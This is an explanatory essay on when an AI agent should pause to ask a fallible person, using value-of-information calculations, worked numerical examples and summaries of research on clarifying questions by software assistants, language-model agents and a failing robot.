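# When an AI agent should pause to ask a fallible person: the value-of-information criterion

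## How to calculate what a person's answer is worth

In decision theory, the value of information is how much getting an answer before acting is expected to improve the outcome of a decision, not counting the cost of asking. Statisticians worked out the calculation for business problems, such as whether to inspect a sample of parts before accepting a delivery. It applies equally to an AI agent, a program or robot that acts on somebody's behalf. The agent can go ahead with an action, drop it, or pause to ask a person, whose time is worth something and who may be wrong. Under decision theory, the agent should ask when the value of information exceeds the query cost. The query cost is everything the question uses up (attention, delay, fees), measured in the same units as the outcomes.

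Raiffa and Schlaifer set out the calculation in what became its standard form in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961), though they thought that any particular formula in the book had probably been published before. Ronald Howard's *Information value theory* (1966) combines the probabilities and economics of a decision to calculate the value of removing or reducing any uncertainty in it. His example was how much a company preparing a sealed bid for a contract should pay a clairvoyant to learn the lowest competing bid.

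### One action, with assumed numbers

Suppose an agent is about to run a command on somebody's computer. The command is harmless with probability 0.95, in which case running it gains 10 points. If it is harmful, running it loses 100 points. Not running it gives 0. These numbers are assumptions picked for easy arithmetic. They leave out any chance of undoing the harm, which would change the results.

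The 0.95 is the agent's prior belief, the probability it assigns before it hears an answer. To compare its options the agent computes the expected utility of each one: the average of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. For acting now, that is

0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 9.5 − 5 = 4.5.

Since 4.5 is more than 0, an agent with nobody to ask should run the command. If p is the probability that the command is harmless, acting and not acting are equally good when 10p = 100(1 − p), which gives p = 10/11, or about 91%. The agent should act if its confidence is above this break-even point and stop if it is below. A harmful command loses ten times what a harmless one gains, so the agent needs to be much more confident than "probably fine" before running it.

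Now give the agent a perfect adviser. Lecture notes for the University of Illinois' *Techniques for Engineering Decisions* define an expert's information as perfect if it is always correct. With such an adviser the agent runs the command in the 95% of cases where it is harmless, and stops in the other 5%:

0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 0 = 9.5.

The difference, 9.5 − 4.5 = 5, is the value of perfect information. All of it comes from the 5% of cases in which the adviser says no and the agent avoids a loss of 100. The answer adds no value when the adviser says yes, because the agent would have acted anyway.

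No answer to this question can be worth more than 5, however reliable the person is. Raiffa and Schlaifer recommend starting with this ceiling because it is easier to compute than the value of any real source of evidence. In the example, the agent can compute it without knowing anything about the person. If asking costs more than 5, the agent can decide not to ask without doing the harder work of estimating the person's reliability.

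### A person who is sometimes wrong

Two numbers describe a fallible adviser here. The catch rate is the chance that the person rejects an action that is in fact harmful, and the pass rate is the chance that the person approves an action that is in fact harmless. Assume a catch rate of 0.80 and a pass rate of 0.95. Over 10,000 commands like this one, the agent should expect:

| | Person approves | Person rejects | Total |
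|---|---|---|---|
| Command is harmless | 9,025 | 475 | 9,500 |
| Command is harmful | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| Total | 9,125 | 875 | 10,000 |

For each answer the person might give, the agent works out what it would believe and do, then averages over the answers. Raiffa and Schlaifer call choosing an act after a given answer "terminal analysis", and averaging over the possible answers before hearing one "preposterior analysis".

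The tool for the first step is Bayes' rule. The probability of a state, given an answer, is the prior probability of that state times the chance of getting the answer in that state, divided by the overall chance of getting the answer. For a rejection:

P(harmless | rejected) = 0.95 × 0.05 / 0.0875 = 0.54.

The table shows the same thing in whole numbers. Of the 875 rejected commands, 475 are harmless, so a command is still more likely harmless than harmful after the person says no. The agent should still stop, because its confidence has fallen from 95% to 54%, well below the break-even of 91%. Running the command would now have an expected utility of 0.54 × 10 − 0.46 × 100, or about −40. An agent that checked only whether the command was probably harmless would make the serious mistake of running it.

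After an approval, confidence rises to about 99% (9,025 of 9,125) and the agent goes ahead. Now the averaging. The agent collects 10 on the harmless commands that the person approves, loses 100 on the harmful ones that slip through, and gets 0 whenever the person says no:

0.9025 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 = 8.025.

Without asking, the agent's expected value is 4.5. The question is therefore worth 3.525, and the agent should ask whenever the query cost is lower than that. Although the person is wrong about a fifth of the harmful commands, their answer is worth about 70% as much as a perfect adviser's.

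Comparing accuracy would have wrongly led the agent not to ask this person. The person is right on 94.25% of commands (9,025 plus 400 out of 10,000), while the agent's own guess, that every command is harmless, is right on 95%. An agent that consulted only people more accurate than itself would therefore never consult this one. But the person's mistakes are mostly false alarms, which lose 10 points each, while the mistakes the person prevents would lose 100 each.

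The value of an answer and the cost of the query must be measured in the same unit to be compared. Raiffa and Schlaifer assume that the total utility is the utility of the final act minus the cost of getting the evidence. They point out that the unit needn't be money; it can be patients cured or hours spent on research, if those are what matter. If a point in the example is a dollar and the person's time is worth 60 dollars an hour, the question is worth asking as long as it takes less than about three and a half minutes, including the time the person needs to get back to what they were doing. Their formula also lets the cost depend on the answer, which seems right for people, since a "no" often comes with a longer conversation than a "yes".

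### An answer that cannot change the action is worth nothing

The whole 3.525 comes from rejections. They occur 8.75% of the time, and on each one the agent avoids an expected loss of about 40 by stopping. Approvals contribute zero, as they did with the perfect adviser. The theory's central condition is that an answer has value only if it could change what the agent does.

In the example the condition takes a simple form. Stopping on every rejection saves the agent 5 × (catch rate), since harmful commands cost it 5 on average and it avoids that fraction of them. It also gives up 9.5 × (1 − pass rate), the gains from harmless commands that the person wrongly rejects. A rejection should change what the agent does only if

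9.5 × (1 − pass rate) < 5 × catch rate.

When this holds, the value of the answer is the right side minus the left. For the person above, that is 4 − 0.475 = 3.525 again. When it fails, the agent should run the command whatever the person says, and the value is 0. (Somebody who was reliably wrong would be useful too, because the agent could do the opposite. The inequality leaves that case out.)

A more nervous adviser might have the same catch rate of 0.80 but a pass rate of only 0.50. The left side is then 4.75 and the right side is 4. This person spots four in five harmful commands, but their answer is worth nothing because they object so often that an objection is only weak evidence of harm. With a catch rate of 0.80, the break-even pass rate is about 58%. An adviser who approves everything has a pass rate of 1 and a catch rate of 0, which makes both sides zero. That answer is also worth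 nothing, because the agent knows it in advance.

The agent's prior belief matters as much as the person's reliability. The table below varies only the prior, with the same payoffs and the original adviser (catch rate 0.80, pass rate 0.95).

| Prior probability that the command is harmless | Best choice without asking | Value of perfect information | Value of this person's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
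| 0.50 | Don't act | 5 | 0 |
| 0.80 | Don't act | 8 | 3.6 |
| 0.90 | Don't act | 9 | 6.55 |
| 0.95 | Act | 5 | 3.525 |
| 0.99 | Act | 1 | 0.305 |
| 0.999 | Act | 0.1 | 0 |

The answer is worth most when the agent's confidence is near the break-even point of 91%, where it is nearly indifferent between acting and stopping and a small change in confidence can decide which it does. Outside the range of roughly 68% to 99.4%, this person's answer can't change what the agent does. At 99.9%, the agent would still be confident enough to act after a rejection. At 50%, it stops by default, and an approval would raise its confidence only to 83%, below the 91% it needs to act.

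The row for 0.50 shows why uncertainty alone is a poor guide to when to ask. An agent is most unsure at 50%, so a rule of "ask when unsure" would have it ask the person every time. Sheridan (1995), in *Reflections on information and information value*, distinguishes information in Claude Shannon's sense, which is the reduction in uncertainty from a message, from information value in Howard's sense, which is how much more one can gain by acting with the knowledge than without it. In the example, the person's answer removes about 0.48 bits of uncertainty when the prior is 0.50 and about 0.12 bits when it is 0.95, yet the answer has no value at 0.50 and some value at 0.95.

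The calculated value of an answer depends heavily on the prior. Raiffa and Schlaifer note that different priors often lead to the same act once a decision maker has plenty of evidence. But whether to gather any evidence depends critically on the prior when there is only one chance to do so or when each attempt carries a fixed cost. They call it the decision maker's unavoidable responsibility to state a prior that reflects their best judgment. For an agent, overconfidence is the obvious danger. An agent that assigns a probability of 0.999 when the true value is 0.95 will value the question at zero, not ask, and forgo a gain of 3.525 without any sign of the error.

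### Why free advice never looks harmful in advance

So far, the lowest value of an answer has been zero. In general, an advisory answer, which the agent weighs as evidence and may overrule, never has negative value by the agent's own estimate, before subtracting the burden of asking.

The proof starts with the default, the act that looks best before asking. After hearing any answer, the agent can still take the default or switch to an act that now looks better, so the best available act is at least as good as the default. Since this is true for every answer, it is true on average, and the default's average is its expected utility before asking. Schwarz gives a compact version in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*. Choosing now gives the maximum of an average, choosing after the answer gives the average of the maxima, and the first can't be larger than the second. Skyrms adds in *The Value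 of Knowledge* that the gain is zero exactly when every answer leads to the same act or the agent is already certain what the answer will be. Each of the useless advisers above meets at least one of these conditions.

Philosophers usually credit the result to I. J. Good, who published it in 1967, but several people had it earlier. Skyrms found a version in two unpublished manuscript pages that Frank Ramsey wrote in the 1920s, and another in Leonard Savage's *Foundations of Statistics* (1954). Torsell's *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (2024) identifies a neglected forerunner in a 1931 paper by Hosiasson. The original argument assumes that the agent learns something for certain. Graves's *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* extends it to evidence that only shifts the probabilities, which is closer to a hedged answer such as "should be OK, I think".

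The agent calculates the expected gain from its own beliefs about the person, and if those beliefs are wrong, even free advice can leave it worse off than never asking. Suppose the agent believes the person has a catch rate of 0.80 and a pass rate of 0.95, but they are actually the nervous adviser, whose pass rate is 0.50. Given its beliefs, the agent stops at every rejection. It averages 0.95 × 0.50 × 10 − 0.05 × 0.20 × 100 = 3.75 per command, compared with 4.5 if it had never asked, so it loses 0.75 per command while expecting to gain 3.525. The agent also does worse than never asking if the person's pass rate really is 0.95 but they catch nothing, in which case it averages 4.025.

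The rates also have to hold for the commands the agent would ask about. A person may catch 80% of harmful commands overall but far fewer of the subtle ones, and the subtle ones may be those that get past the agent's own checks. I don't see a way to correct for this within the formula, so someone has to measure how well the person judges commands like those.

The proof also requires that the agent be free to overrule the person. An agent that knew the nervous adviser's true rates would listen to them, run the command anyway and keep its 4.5, whereas a binding answer, such as a veto, would leave it with 3.75. An agent that is allowed to overrule people but always gives way also gets 3.75. Skyrms makes the point more generally, requiring the decision maker to be sure that it will update its beliefs correctly and then choose the act that looks best. His counterexample is a compulsive loser who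 draws the right conclusion from the evidence and then picks the worst option.

Finally, asking must not change what the act would do. Skyrms illustrates this with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and checks that it is dry by lighting it, which uses it up. Schwarz goes further and calls Good's conclusion clearly false when stated without conditions. In one of his cases, a reader choosing between a crime novel and a biography does better not to find out first who the villain is. In some others, a predictor has filled boxes with money based on a forecast of what the agent will do. He also argues that even under the familiar assumptions, the usual proof uses a shortcut to calculate the value of learning first and choosing later.

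This criticism of the general theorem seems right to me, but it matters little here because asking whether a command is safe normally doesn't change what the command does. The common exception is delay. The situation may get worse while the person thinks, and that loss should be included in the query cost. If waiting would change which action is best, subtracting a query cost isn't enough, and the agent has to compare acting now with acting later as separate options.

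### Facts and wishes

A person can know more than the agent about the facts, such as whether another program still needs a file or why a part jammed. They can also know more about their own wishes, such as whether they'd rather have the cheap flight or the early one.

The formulas are the same whether the agent is unsure about the world or about the person's preferences. In either case, it needs a list of possibilities, a probability for each, and the utility of each act under each possibility. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies the formulas to a language-model agent that can question its user. It defines the unknown as the user's true goals and preferences. In its flight and shopping tasks, the unknown is what the user wants, but in its medical diagnosis task it is a disease. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (Pathak and Krishna, 2026) deals only with facts.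 Its simulated person knows why a robot's attempt failed and names the true cause 80% of the time.

For a factual question, a researcher can measure the catch rate and pass rate by staging cases with a known truth and counting how often people get it right. But people are normally the authority on their own wishes, and there is often no known right answer to score them against. They can still misread the question, say yes without thinking, or want something else an hour later. Even so, it would be odd to call someone 80% reliable about which flight they prefer, in the way they might be 80% reliable about whether a gripper is jammed.

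Whether the agent is asking about facts or wishes also affects how long asking will stay worthwhile. An agent with better sensors or more knowledge can come to know the facts better than the person does, and then the person's answer may no longer change anything. Greater capability helps less with wishes. Dong and colleagues argue that no model, however capable, can settle a request like "book a flight to London" without some input from outside the model. I'd soften that slightly, since an agent that has seen someone's last fifty bookings can guess a good deal, though those bookings are still input from the person.

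### One question, or more than one

A myopic calculation values a single question as if the agent had to decide immediately after the answer. A non-myopic calculation also counts later questions, later evidence and later actions. All the calculations above are myopic, so they can undervalue a question, because two answers in a row may change an action that neither could change alone. The myopic version is attractive because it needs only a prior, the payoffs, two rates and a penalty for asking. Dong and colleagues use it for a similar reason. Before each question, their agent simulates the possible replies one step ahead and subtracts a fixed penalty per question, and it commits to an action as soon as no single question is worth asking.

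## Software assistants that choose between acting and asking, from LookOut to language models

By 1999, LookOut, a scheduling assistant for Microsoft's email program Outlook, was choosing between acting and asking by comparing expected utilities. As Horvitz explains in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, it analysed each email its user opened and estimated the probability that the user would want to check the calendar or schedule something. The estimate came from a text classifier that Microsoft's researchers first trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. Depending on the probability, LookOut did nothing, asked whether the user wanted help, or opened a draft appointment with its best guess at the date and time.

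### LookOut's two thresholds

Each of the three options has one utility if the user wants to schedule something and another if they don't. Horvitz gives the equations but no values, so the numbers below are assumptions.

| | User wants to schedule | User doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1 | 0 |
| Do nothing | 0.4 | 1 |
| Ask | 0.85 | 0.7 |

Doing nothing scores 0.4 when the user wants help, because they can still open the calendar themselves. Asking is always slightly worse than the best outcome because it interrupts users, and the interruption annoys them more if they weren't planning to schedule anything.

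If p is the probability that the user wants to schedule something, the expected utilities are:

- acting: p
- doing nothing: 0.4p + (1 − p) = 1 − 0.6p
- asking: 0.85p + 0.7(1 − p) = 0.7 + 0.15p

Doing nothing and asking are equally good when 1 − 0.6p = 0.7 + 0.15p, which gives p = 0.40. Asking and acting are equally good when 0.7 + 0.15p = p, which gives p of about 0.82. The assistant should therefore do nothing below 0.40, ask between the two thresholds and act above 0.82. If it couldn't ask, it should do nothing below 0.625 and act above it. Asking helps most at that point, where it is worth 0.79 and either alternative is worth 0.625.

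These thresholds are the value-of-information rule in another form. If the user always answers correctly, asking yields the utility of the best outcome, 1, minus the query cost. The utilities for asking therefore imply a query cost of 0.15 when the user wants help and 0.30 when they don't. At p = 0.40, the value of perfect information (1 − 0.76) and the expected query cost (0.4 × 0.15 + 0.6 × 0.30) are both 0.24.

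Suppose now that an unwanted action has a utility of −2 instead of 0, perhaps because the assistant sends the invitation instead of drafting it. Acting is then worth 3p − 2, and the upper threshold rises to about 0.95. The lower threshold stays at 0.40, because it compares doing nothing with asking and neither of those has changed. (Horvitz puts utilities on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding 2 to every utility and dividing by 3 would bring these back onto it without moving either threshold.)

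These figures assume that the user never answers wrongly. If the user gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, whichever answer is right, and the assistant follows it, the original utilities of asking fall to 0.79 and 0.60. The range in which asking is best shrinks from 0.40–0.82 to about 0.51–0.74. With the −2 penalty, the range is about 0.61–0.92. The lower threshold now depends on the penalty too, because a mistaken "yes" leads to the bad outcome.

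LookOut's users could enter their own utilities or set the two thresholds directly. A threshold set by hand still implies utilities. For example, a user who set the upper threshold to 0.95 and accepted the other numbers above would be giving an unwanted action a utility of about −2. Horvitz also notes that the thresholds should change with the situation. The threshold for acting should rise when the user is concentrating on something else, because an unwanted action is worse, and fall when the user is in a hurry, because failing to help is worse.

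LookOut could also do less when it was unsure. If it couldn't work out the day of a meeting, it showed the relevant week of the calendar instead of guessing the day, so a mistake would do less harm. Horvitz reports a study of how long users like to read a message before accepting help, but no test of whether the thresholds served users better than a simpler rule.

### Choosing among many questions

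LookOut had essentially one thing to ask, which was whether the user wanted its help. A language model can ask almost anything, so it has to pick a question as well as decide whether to ask one. The method that Dong and colleagues propose does both with one calculation, which the agent repeats at every turn:

1. The model states its belief, a probability for each thing the user might want or each condition they might have. From this the agent computes the expected utility of the best act available now.
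2. The agent takes a small set of candidate questions, all yes/no or multiple choice. In the 20 Questions game, for example, the model writes five.
3. For each question, the model predicts how the user would reply under each possibility. Weighting these predictions by the belief gives the probability of each reply.
4. For each possible reply, the agent adds the imagined exchange to the conversation and has the model state its belief again. It then computes the expected utility of the best act under the new belief.
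5. The agent averages those utilities over the replies, subtracts the utility from step 1 and then subtracts a fixed cost per question. If the best question still shows a gain, the agent asks it and starts again with the real answer. Otherwise it commits to the act that looks best.

The textbook method calculates the new belief in step 4 with Bayes' rule. Here the model generates it directly, so the imagined beliefs may not average out to the agent's starting belief. The proof that free advice never looks harmful in advance requires that they do. Otherwise, the computed value of a question can be too high, or negative even before the cost of asking is subtracted.

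Because the cost of a question is fixed, the agent is more willing to ask when the stakes are higher. Dong and colleagues tested this with two guessing games. In one, the agent identifies an animal from a list of 100 and earns 1 point for a correct guess. In the other, it uses real conversations between doctors and patients to pick one of 15 diseases and earns 10 points if it is right. At a cost of 0.05 per question, a question is worth asking if it raises the chance of a correct guess by at least 5 percentage points in the animal game, but only half a percentage point in the disease game.

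In one pair of example dialogues, the agent stopped asking about the animal after eight questions, when the model was only 55% confident but had the right answer, an alpaca. Under a rule of "ask until 90% confident", it would have continued to question 17 and given the same answer. In the medical dialogue, the agent would have stopped after nine questions under the 90% rule, with a wrong diagnosis of irritable bowel syndrome. Instead, it calculated that another question was worth 0.70 points, well above the penalty for asking it, so it continued to question 13 and changed its diagnosis to constipation.

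In one of the two other tasks, the agent saw five rounds of a user's past flight choices and predicted which of three new flights they would prefer. In the other, it shopped online from instructions with details removed, such as "buy a t-shirt" without the size or colour. The models were GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both from 2025. The researchers compared their method with asking nothing, asking a fixed number of questions, telling the model to ask when it needed to, and asking until the model's stated confidence passed a threshold. They tried several settings for the fixed number and the threshold and used the best for the comparison.

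The paper reports that its method matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. The main comparison is on the combined guessing games at a cost of 0.01, where the method scored 14.14 with GPT-4.1 and the best confidence threshold scored 11.49. These scores appear to be totals over ten animal games and one diagnosis, which would make the maximum 20 before costs.

| Method (GPT-4.1, combined guessing games) | Cost 0.01 | Cost 0.05 |
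|---|---|---|
| Ask nothing | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Tell the model to ask when needed | 10.26 | 2.89 |
| Best confidence threshold | 11.49 | 7.84 |
| Best fixed number of questions | 14.40 | 8.30 |
| Value of information | 14.14 | 9.07 |

At the lower cost, allowing twenty questions every time did slightly better than the value calculation. That makes sense, because limiting questions gains little when each has such a low cost. The method also fell 0.01 to 0.02 short of the best alternative on the shopping task at a cost of 0.05, so the count of 18 presumably includes small shortfalls as matches. The published tables give two different scores for Gemini on the guessing games at a cost of 0.01, 8.64 and 7.38, although the method leads in both tables.

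The method's clear losses came when the penalty for asking a question was high. With Gemini on the guessing games, it scored 1.38 at a penalty of 0.10, against 2.28 for a 50% confidence threshold. At 0.20 it scored −0.96, against 0 for never asking. An agent with accurate beliefs shouldn't do worse on average than never asking, so the model most likely overestimated how much it would learn. Dong and colleagues found that the models' stated probabilities were less accurate for diseases than for animals. The method removes the need to tune a threshold for each task and penalty, but someone still has to check whether the model's probabilities are accurate.

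### Users who answer wrongly, and agents that misuse the answer

None of the users in these experiments is described as giving wrong answers, and no experiment varies how reliable they are. The formula could account for wrong answers, since step 3 requires the probability of each reply under each possibility, and those probabilities needn't be 0 or 1. But in the medical game, the model only fills in the typical "yes" or "no" for each disease and doesn't allow for a patient who has the symptom but says they don't.

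Suppose an agent is 85% sure that a patient has disease A and gives the other 15% to disease B. One symptom separates them perfectly, and a correct diagnosis earns 10 points. Diagnosing A immediately earns 8.5 points on average. If the agent assumes the patient always answers correctly, it expects asking about the symptom to raise this to 10, so it values the question at 1.5. But if the patient is right only 80% of the time, an answer that points to B still leaves A more likely (about 59%), so the question is worth nothing. An agent that trusts the patient completely will follow the answer anyway and score 8 on average, which is half a point less than diagnosing A immediately, even before subtracting the penalty for asking.

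Step 3 therefore needs measured error rates for fallible people. A language model's predictions are a poor substitute, as the error rates in permission prompts for coding agents will show.

A language model may also ignore or misread a good answer. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines a question's value by how the agent performs after asking it. From the same point in a conversation, it runs the agent several times after asking the question and several times without forcing it to ask, then takes the difference in average results. That difference can be negative even when asking carries no penalty, and it changes as training makes the agent better at using answers or at managing without them.

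Huang and colleagues tested a method adapted from Dong and colleagues' calculation on a small model, Qwen3-4B. The model scored higher with the method than without it in most of the ten benchmark settings. Its score rose from 26.74 to 49.19 on a travel-planning task but fell from 49.12 to 38.96 on a task called Telepathy. The agent that Huang and colleagues trained on the measured differences had the highest average in all ten settings. Their approach needs an environment where the same conversation can be replayed many times with the user's true goal held fixed, which is easy with a simulated user but hard with a person.

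### Missing details in a tool call

Many software agents act by calling tools, which are pieces of software that need particular inputs, called parameters. These agents can ask about the parameters instead of asking more broadly what the user wants. A tool that books flights, for example, may need a date, a departure airport and a cabin class, and each parameter has a limited set of allowed values. *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents* (Suri, Mathur and colleagues, 2026) describes SAGE-Agent, a system that uses this structure. It tracks which values the user's request leaves open, separately from the model's uncertainty about its own predictions. It then ranks questions by the value of perfect information about the parameters, minus a penalty that discourages repeated questions.

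Suri and colleagues report that SAGE-Agent covered 7–39% more of what ambiguous tasks required than strong alternatives did, while asking 1.5 to 2.7 times fewer questions. They also used the same measure of uncertainty as a training signal. Training with it raised accuracy on When2Call, which tests how well a model chooses when to call a tool, from 36.5% to 65.2% for a 3-billion-parameter model and from 36.7% to 62.9% for a 7-billion-parameter model.

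The value of perfect information is an upper bound on the value of asking, so it suits parameters that users know for certain, such as the city they want to fly to. Ranking questions by it can put them in the wrong order when users know some parameters much better than others. For example, a booking reference might have the highest value of perfect information of all the missing parameters, yet be a poor choice of question if people often misremember it and the agent could look it up in their email.

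### Acting as a way of getting a correction

In the calculations so far, the agent learns only by asking. But a user who gets the wrong result will often say so. LookOut benefited from this, since it left the draft appointment open for the user to change. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, add the possibility to the calculation. Their method, REVOIR, compares the value of asking with a fuller value of acting:

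value of acting = expected reward now + chance of a correction × (expected reward after the correction − cost of the correction).

Here is a worked example with assumed numbers. The agent is 70% sure what a request means. A result that fits what the user meant is worth 1 and any other result is worth 0. A question costs 0.1 and always settles the matter. If the agent gets only one attempt, acting is worth 0.7 and asking is worth 0.9, so it should ask. If the user will correct a wrong result, also at a cost of 0.1, acting is worth

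0.7 + 0.3 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.97,

and the agent should go ahead. Asking takes up the user's time on every request, while a correction takes it up only on the 30% that the agent gets wrong.

Asking can still be better than acting first in two cases. The first is when a mistake does harm before it is corrected. In this example, acting first is better only if a wrong attempt, including the correction, reduces the value of the outcome by less than about 0.33. That is true of a draft answer but may well be false of an email already sent. The second is when the user doesn't notice the mistake. If the user notices only half of the wrong results, acting is worth 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.835, which is less than asking is worth. Acting is better only if the user notices more than about 74% of mistakes.

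In its question-answering experiments, REVOIR sets the chance of a correction to 1 minus the probability of the agent's leading interpretation. This generously assumes that the user catches every wrong guess.

Those experiments used CondAmbigQA, a set of 2,000 ambiguous questions. For instance, "Who played Santa in Miracle on 34th St?" has a different answer for each version of the film. Another language model played the user and had access to the intended reading. It answered questions about that reading or, in one version of the test, corrected wrong answers. The experiments penalized messages by length rather than by a fixed amount per question, with no penalty up to a word budget and an increasing penalty beyond it.

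With the largest budget and a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, REVOIR asked an average of 5.57 questions when its first answer was final. When the user could correct that answer, it asked 2.58 questions and received 1.27 corrections, for a total of 3.85. For a variant that chose questions by how much they reduced uncertainty, ignoring whether the answer would improve, the combined total of questions and corrections rose from 9.06 to 10.21. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues describe REVOIR as the only method that needed less clarification in total once users could make corrections. This is true at six of its seven budgets. At the smallest, questions fell from 1.94 to 1.00, but the total rose to 2.24.

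The quality of the answers varied less. On a scale from 0 to 1, REVOIR scored between 0.54 and 0.57 across all these settings, compared with 0.49 for answering straight away and 0.62 for a model that had seen the correct answer. A model can also avoid choosing between asking and guessing by covering several readings at once. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite did this when it listed the actors from four versions of the Santa film, and its direct answers outscored every method that asked questions, though the scoring didn't penalise long answers. A reader who wanted one name might mind the length, but skimming a list may still be less work than answering a question.

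In a second benchmark, called ADAPT, an agent prepares meals in a simulated kitchen for users with unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. Nobody corrects the agent there, and its plan is final. With some example users to learn from, REVOIR satisfied 56% of the preferences of users it hadn't seen before. A model trained specifically to ask satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. Without the examples, REVOIR roughly matched an agent that always asked, while asking one eleventh as many questions.

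Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tested an inattentive user who brushed off 20% of the agent's questions with replies like "Just go with your best guess." REVOIR remained the most accurate method when its answer was final. This is some evidence of robustness, but a brush-off is easier to handle than a wrong answer because it leaves the agent's belief roughly unchanged instead of pushing it the wrong way.

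A small check against people suggests that real users would correct the agent less often than the simulated user did. Nine volunteers read logged conversations and judged whether the last answer would have satisfied them. They agreed with 64 of the simulated user's 71 acceptances but only 8 of its 18 rejections. In six of the cases where people were more lenient, the answer looked fine but conflicted with the question's intended meaning, which is the kind of mistake users need to catch. With only 18 rejections, the rate of agreement on them is very uncertain. But if real users let half of the wrong answers through, acting first can stop being the better choice, as the example above shows.

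### Measuring what each unasked fact costs

An agent that asks fewer questions might be choosing them well or missing things. To tell which, a researcher needs to know what each question was worth. In *From Questions to Decisions*, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) calculate this for the 43 planning tasks in their Ask2Decide benchmark, such as scheduling drivers or assigning nurses. The agent gets a request and some incomplete records. An operator, played by a person or a language model, knows facts that are missing from both.

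An optimisation program scores each plan from 0 (the best possible) to 1 (impossible to carry out). For each hidden fact, it scores the plans in two versions of the problem, one where the fact holds and one where it doesn't. It then finds the plan whose worse score across the two versions is lowest, and that worse score is the fact's regret. If one plan is best in both versions, the regret is zero and asking about the fact can't help.

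Unlike the value of information, regret uses no probabilities, but it sets an upper limit on that value. Whatever probability the agent gives the fact, the safest plan's expected loss can't exceed the regret, and knowing the truth can at best reduce that loss to zero. Perfect information about the fact is therefore never worth more than the regret, so researchers can label a question's maximum value without knowing what the agent believed.

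In one task, the agent plans rides for two vehicles. The recorded return deadline for vehicle 1 is 11:40, but today it must be back by 10:00. This fact has a regret of 0.353 when judged against the records alone, but only 0.007 for an agent that knows all the other hidden facts. An unrecorded limit of 25 minutes per ride has a regret of 0 against the records alone and 0.141 for an agent that knows the other hidden facts. A myopic calculation that starts from the records would therefore assign zero value to a question about the ride limit, although the limit matters once the agent knows the rest.

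A fact can also reduce profit without being worth asking about. In a sweet-blending task, today's prices for glucose syrup and maltose both reduce the profit, but only the maltose price changes the best recipe. Once the agent knows the other facts, not knowing the glucose price causes no regret, because no recipe could have avoided that loss.

Tang and colleagues paired many of the facts that matter with "twins", facts of the same kind about a different object that don't change the best plan. For instance, vehicle 2 also has a new deadline, but it doesn't affect which plan is best. An agent that reasons about its plan should find out the relevant facts much more often than their twins.

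The four tested models learned the relevant facts only slightly more often than the twins. GPT-6.1 Sol, the strongest, learned 52% of the relevant facts and 41% of the twins before submitting its first plan. The gap was 7 percentage points for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 5 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and GLM-5.3 Flash asked almost nothing. On 17 of the larger tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol asked about 11 questions per task and learned 37% of the relevant facts and 39% of the twins.

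Most of the loss came from missing facts. The models' average loss was between 0.03 and 0.26 when the researchers gave them every fact at the start, and between 0.60 and 0.98 when they had to ask. When they had to ask, between 58% and 98% of their first plans were impossible to carry out. The task is harder than some real jobs because the operator answers only questions about specific objects. A real dispatcher asked "Is anything unusual today?" would probably mention a broken-down truck, but the operator in this task doesn't answer such a general question.

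The models could revise their plans twice after a rejection, and their losses fell to between 0.42 and 0.62. Even GLM-5.3 Flash, which asked less than one question per task, improved from 0.98 to 0.62. Here too, the models could get information by submitting a wrong plan.

How much an agent learns from a reply depends on the person. When 19 people played the operator in 79 sessions, 43% of their replies to a wrong plan left out the fact that would have corrected it. They often just said the plan was wrong. A language model with ordinary instructions for the same role left the fact out only 7% of the time, so an agent tested on simulated users like that one will seem to learn more from its mistakes than it would with people. The difference had little effect on the final plans of the agent in that study. After its revisions, 7.6% of its plans were still impossible to carry out when it worked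 with people, compared with 6.1% when it worked with the simulated operator.

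## A robot that has failed and can ask someone who is right 80% of the time

In Pathak and Krishna's robot benchmark, a simulated robot arm has tried to fetch an object and failed. Each possible cause has its own repair. If the grip was too weak, for example, the robot should squeeze harder and try again. The robot can carry out the repair that matches its own diagnosis, or it can first ask a person what went wrong. A script plays the person, naming the true cause 80% of the time, giving an unhelpful reply such as "hard to say from here" 15% of the time, and naming a wrong cause 5% of the time.

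Pathak and Krishna measure penalties in units of one retry. The penalty is 1 for the right repair and 10 more for a wrong one, because the robot has to carry it out, undo it and start again. Asking a question has a penalty of 3, because it interrupts the person.

### The break-even accuracy

Let p be the probability that the robot's own diagnosis is right. The expected cost of acting on it is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 11 = 11 − 10p.

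A robot that asks pays 3, follows any definite answer, and goes back to its own diagnosis if the reply is unhelpful. Its expected cost is

3 + 0.80 × 1 + 0.05 × 11 + 0.15 × (11 − 10p) = 6 − 1.5p.

Asking and acting have the same average loss when 8.5p = 5, or p = 0.588. A robot that is right 40% of the time should ask, because its average loss is 5.4 if it asks and 7.0 if it acts. A robot that is right 80% of the time should act, which lowers its average loss from 4.8 to 3.0.

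Leaving out the 3 for the question, the value of the answer is 10 × (0.80 − 0.85p). The person gives a definite answer 85% of the time. Following those answers leads to the right repair in 80% of all cases, while the robot's own diagnosis would have been right in 0.85p of them. Each extra right repair saves 10. Setting this value equal to the query cost gives a general formula:

break-even accuracy = (chance of a right answer − query cost ÷ extra cost of a wrong repair) ÷ chance of a definite answer.

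| Query cost | Extra cost of a wrong repair | Answers right / wrong | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 80% / 5% | 0.82 |
| 3 | 10 | 80% / 5% | 0.59 |
| 6 | 10 | 80% / 5% | 0.24 |
| 10 | 10 | 80% / 5% | never ask |
| 3 | 10 | 50% / 35% | 0.24 |
| 3 | 100 | 80% / 5% | 0.91 |
| 3 | no limit | 80% / 5% | 0.94 |

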